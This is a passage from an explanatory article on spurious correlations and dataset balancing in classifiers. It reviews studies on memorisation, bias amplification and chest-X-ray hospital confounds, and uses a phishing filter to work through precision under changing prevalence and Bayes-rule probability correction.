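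They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, since they did not manipulate the gradients to see whether the outcome changed. The ratio of gradients is also hard to interpret. It was about 9 in the one-layer networks that never learned the rule, but any network that settles on a compromise would have roughly this ratio. At a compromise, the gradients from the aligned and conflicting examples cancel, and because there are nine times as many aligned examples, each one's gradient is about a ninth as large.

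Chou and Hoang did not rule out a simpler explanation. A network has to learn to distinguish odd numbers from even ones both to use the shortcut and to work out whether the sum is odd. They measured how well the heads' outputs separated odd numbers from even ones, on a scale with a maximum of 0.87. The largest network scored 0.80 when it relied most on the shortcut, compared with 0.29 at the equivalent point in balanced training. The network may therefore have learned part of the rule by learning the shortcut. Learning to detect urgent wording would not give a phishing filter the same head start, because urgent wording is not part of checking an account number.

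Whether a sum is odd or even is also unusually hard to learn gradually. Knowing four of the five numbers doesn't help predict whether the sum is odd, so a network that has learned most of the rule still does no better than guessing. By contrast, a phishing filter that has learned only to check the sender's address catches some phishing, and training can build on that. When Chou and Hoang made the task easier by using numbers from 0 to 10, the largest network learned the rule in all 10 runs at every ratio, including on balanced data.

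The benefit of depth was less consistent than the effect of imbalance. In one variant, the label was the sum's remainder after division by three, and the shortcut was the largest number's remainder after the same division. A one-layer network succeeded in 15 of 30 runs on this variant, while no two-layer network succeeded in more than 8. With a stronger penalty on large weights, the largest network learned the rule in 21 of 30 runs at 90% alignment, but later lost it in 15 of those.

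These results show that a model trained on balanced data can fail to learn any rule. A developer would see this as accuracy near 50% in every cell. The results are still a poor reason to unbalance a phishing dataset, given how much balancing helped on the image and text benchmarks described earlier.

### Memorising the rare examples

A model can also fit balanced data by memorising it. The risk is greatest when the balance comes from repeating or reweighting a few examples. NEST-Phish has 69 calm legitimate e-mails and 8 urgent ones. A developer could balance them by showing a filter each urgent one nearly nine times as often, but the filter would still have only 8 urgent legitimate e-mails to learn from.

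In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different sizes, weighting the training examples so that every cell counted equally. On CelebA, their smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the test images in its worst cell. The largest networks made no mistakes on the training images but misclassified more than 60% of the test images in their worst cell.

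Sagawa and colleagues' explanation resembles the one Puli and colleagues later gave for ordinary training. A network that uses the cue has to memorise only the conflicting examples, while one that uses the intended feature has to memorise every example in which that feature is unclear. Training favours whichever solution requires less memorising. Reweighting does not change how much each solution has to memorise, because the number of distinct conflicting examples stays the same. Sagawa and colleagues note that once a linear model can separate the training data perfectly, long training leads to the same max-margin classifier with or without the weights.

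When Sagawa and colleagues discarded aligned examples from CelebA until each cell had equally many images, keeping only 3.4% of the data, a large network's error in the worst cell fell to 15.1%. That was lower than the small network's worst-cell error with all the data, and the average error was about the same.

Later experiments support the distinction between repeating examples and discarding them. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, balanced the cells of four benchmarks by each method. On CelebA and CivilComments, accuracy in the worst cell fell sharply during training when they repeated or reweighted the rare examples. On MultiNLI, it fell when they reweighted them. It did not collapse when they discarded examples. However, LaBonte and colleagues found that larger pretrained models generally do better in the worst cell,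 provided that the developer balances the classes suitably, so model size alone is not the problem.

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) ran a simulation much like that of Puli and colleagues, with and without the random numbers that a model can use for memorising. Without these numbers, the model could not memorise. It learned the cue first, but its errors on conflicting examples then pushed it towards the intended feature. Chou and Hoang describe a similar sequence.

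Bayat and colleagues used this analysis to design a training method that needs no labels for the cue. It predicts each example with a network that did not train on it, and puts more emphasis on the examples this network misclassifies. Accuracy in the worst cell of CelebA rose from 54.3% to 89.9%, but on CivilComments it rose only from 67.2% to 68.1%.

In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for where a network stores the memorised examples. They switched off up to three channels (groups of units that detect the same pattern) in a network trained on Waterbirds. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 points in the conflicting cells and by at most about 2 points in the aligned ones. Test accuracy in the conflicting cells stayed fairly stable, which suggests that those channels held information about particular training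 images. But the effect was small in absolute terms. Twelve points is about 22 of the 184 training images of landbirds on water, and the intact network had classified only 48% of the 184 correctly.

### A balanced cue can still show in the output

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, balanced the training data for models that label objects or actions in photographs. They discarded images until each label occurred about equally often with men and with women. To find out whether gender still affected the models, they trained a second classifier to guess the gender of the person in a photograph from a model's scores alone. Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. For comparison, they also tried to guess gender from the correct labels, after adding random errors until the labels were as inaccurate as the model. The results on COCO (objects) and imSitu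 (actions) were:

| Gender guessed from | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Labels with random errors | 60.5% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| The model's scores | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Difference between the last two | 9.9 points | 10.4 points | 20.5 points | 21.6 points |

Balancing removed most of the information about gender from the labels, but the models' scores still contained more of it than their accuracy would explain. Wang and colleagues call this difference "bias amplification", and balancing did not reduce it.

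They attribute it to the models' use of unlabelled cues that were related to the balanced cue. For example, if children often appear in photographs of cooking, a model may learn to associate children with cooking. Since children appear more often with women than with men across all the photographs, the model will then label women as cooking too often.

Part of the difference may come from the measurement, because the second classifier used the models' detailed scores while the comparison used yes-or-no labels. A score can reflect faint evidence of gender without changing the model's answer, so the gap probably overstates the effect on the labels the models assign. The measure also doesn't show whether the models make more mistakes about women or about men.

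Wang and colleagues had more success with adversarial training, in which one network learns to predict gender from the model's internal features while the model is trained to make those predictions fail. On the original imSitu data, this reduced the difference from 20.5 points to 6.6. The model's F1 score fell by only 2.3 points, compared with 6.2 for balancing.

A larger study, *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar conclusion about balancing after training more than 150 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Balancing gender against occupation weakened the association between them, but the researchers don't consider this enough to make the model behave fairly in later uses.

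Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tried balancing gender against related items such as computers and briefcases. This reduced the models' tendency to favour one gender in images without relevant evidence, but it made the correction for occupations less effective. They think the requirements competed because no selection of the data could satisfy all of them at once. A designer who balances more cues may therefore balance the most important ones less well.

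### What discarding data costs

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, measured the benefit and harm of balancing in chest X-rays. They used four public collections, each from a different hospital system, and nine labels, most for single diseases. For each label, they trained a network on one collection, added a second, and compared accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis. Adding the second hospital lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though the test included patients from that hospital. Apparently the networks had learned to use the hospital as a cue, like those in Zech and colleagues' study.

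To remove the correlation between hospital and disease, researchers have discarded images without the disease from the hospital where it was rarer. This can eliminate most of a collection. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the 243,000 images in one collection and in 1.3% of the 113,000 in another. The smaller collection has about 1,500 images with pneumonia, so raising its rate to 6.8% means keeping only about 22,000 images and discarding the other 91,000.

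Balancing improved accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had done harm, but the balanced combination was better than the first hospital's data alone in only 33 of those 45. Balancing also made the result worse in 26 of the 61 cases where adding the second hospital had helped. Losing training data seems to explain part of the harm. The balanced combination did worse than a single hospital's data in 27% of all cases, but in only 16% when Compton and colleagues kept the amount of training data the same.

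Another possible reason balancing can fail, based on earlier theoretical work, is that hospital and disease may be independent across the whole dataset but still related among images that look alike. Suppose a hazy patch can come either from disease or from one hospital's scanner. If a network cannot identify which hospital an image came from, it must estimate how much of the haze is due to the scanner. That estimate will be wrong in data where hospital and disease are related differently. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, and the networks' internal features identified the hospital less reliably for that label than for the others (93% compared with 99%). This fits the theory, but a single label is weak evidence for it.

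The improvements may also come partly from a change in prevalence. Discarding healthy images makes disease more common in the training data, so a network becomes more likely to diagnose it. That raises accuracy on patients with the disease and lowers it on healthy ones, even if the network has learned nothing new about lungs. For pneumonia, the median accuracy in the worst cell was only 16%, so the worst cells were probably those of patients with the disease, where this shift would raise accuracy.

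### From a balanced test to a real inbox

The same dependence on prevalence matters when a phishing filter goes into use. Suppose a filter catches 95% of phishing e-mails (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate ones (its false-positive rate). On a test set with equal classes, 95% of the e-mails it flags are phishing (its precision).

In an inbox where 1% of messages are phishing, 10,000 messages contain 100 phishing e-mails and 9,900 legitimate ones. The filter flags 95 of the phishing e-mails and 495 of the legitimate ones, so its precision is 95/590, or about 16%. In general, if $s$ is the sensitivity, $f$ the false-positive rate and $\pi$ the share of phishing,

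$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

| Share of phishing | Precision of the same filter |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The filter is the same in all of these rows, and it may follow the intended rule. It would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% to reach 90% precision when 1% of messages are phishing. A small balanced test set can't establish such a low rate. If the filter flagged none of the 200 legitimate e-mails in the made-up set of 400, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which would mean a precision of about 39%.

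If the filter gives each e-mail a probability of being phishing, a developer can correct that probability for the new class frequencies. Let $q$ be the filter's probability, $\pi$ the share of phishing in the training data and $\pi'$ the share in the inbox. Bayes' rule gives the corrected probability $q'$:

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If a filter is trained on equal classes and then used on an inbox where 1% of e-mails are phishing, the correction divides the odds of phishing by 99. A probability of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, becomes 16%. An e-mail needs an original probability of 99% to reach 50% after the correction.

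The correction changes what the scores mean, and therefore where to set the threshold for a warning, but it doesn't change the order of the e-mails, so it can't help the filter separate phishing from legitimate mail any better. It also assumes that the filter's probabilities were accurate on the training distribution, and that the mix of e-mails within each class is the same in the inbox as in training.

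Balancing urgency breaks this last assumption if urgency is still more common in real phishing. The developer can then make the adjustment mentioned earlier, by also multiplying the odds by

$$\frac{P(\text{cue value} \mid \text{phishing})}{P(\text{cue value} \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

with both rates measured in real mail. The formula works if urgency was equally common in both classes during training and the e-mails within each cell are otherwise like those in the inbox.

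In NEST-Phish, 62% of phishing e-mails and 10% of legitimate ones are urgent, so the multiplier is about 6.0 for an urgent e-mail and 0.42 for a calm one. An e-mail that the filter originally gave a 95% probability of being phishing would drop to about 53% if it was urgent and about 7% if it was calm.

### When ignoring a cue costs accuracy

Leaving out such an adjustment can reduce accuracy, but only if the cue still predicts the label when the classifier is used and the intended features leave some cases undecided. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on a cue and error on test data from the training distribution, so using the cue can improve performance on that data. The earlier argument that balancing removes useful default knowledge concerns the same loss of accuracy.

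Suppose a filter is equally likely to see either class, and checking the sender and the request classifies 80% of e-mails correctly but gives no indication about the rest. If the filter guesses on the rest, its accuracy is 90%. If it uses urgency instead, and urgency predicts the class correctly for about 77% of them, as it did across NEST-Phish, its accuracy rises to about 95%. If the filter could classify every e-mail correctly from the sender and the request, urgency would not improve its accuracy.

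The gain lasts only as long as the correlation does. If urgency predicted the correct label for only 40% of the undecided e-mails in a new inbox, using it would lower accuracy from 90% to 88%. Attackers can cause this change by writing calmly once they notice that filters penalise urgency, but they can't as easily stop asking for payment to the wrong account.
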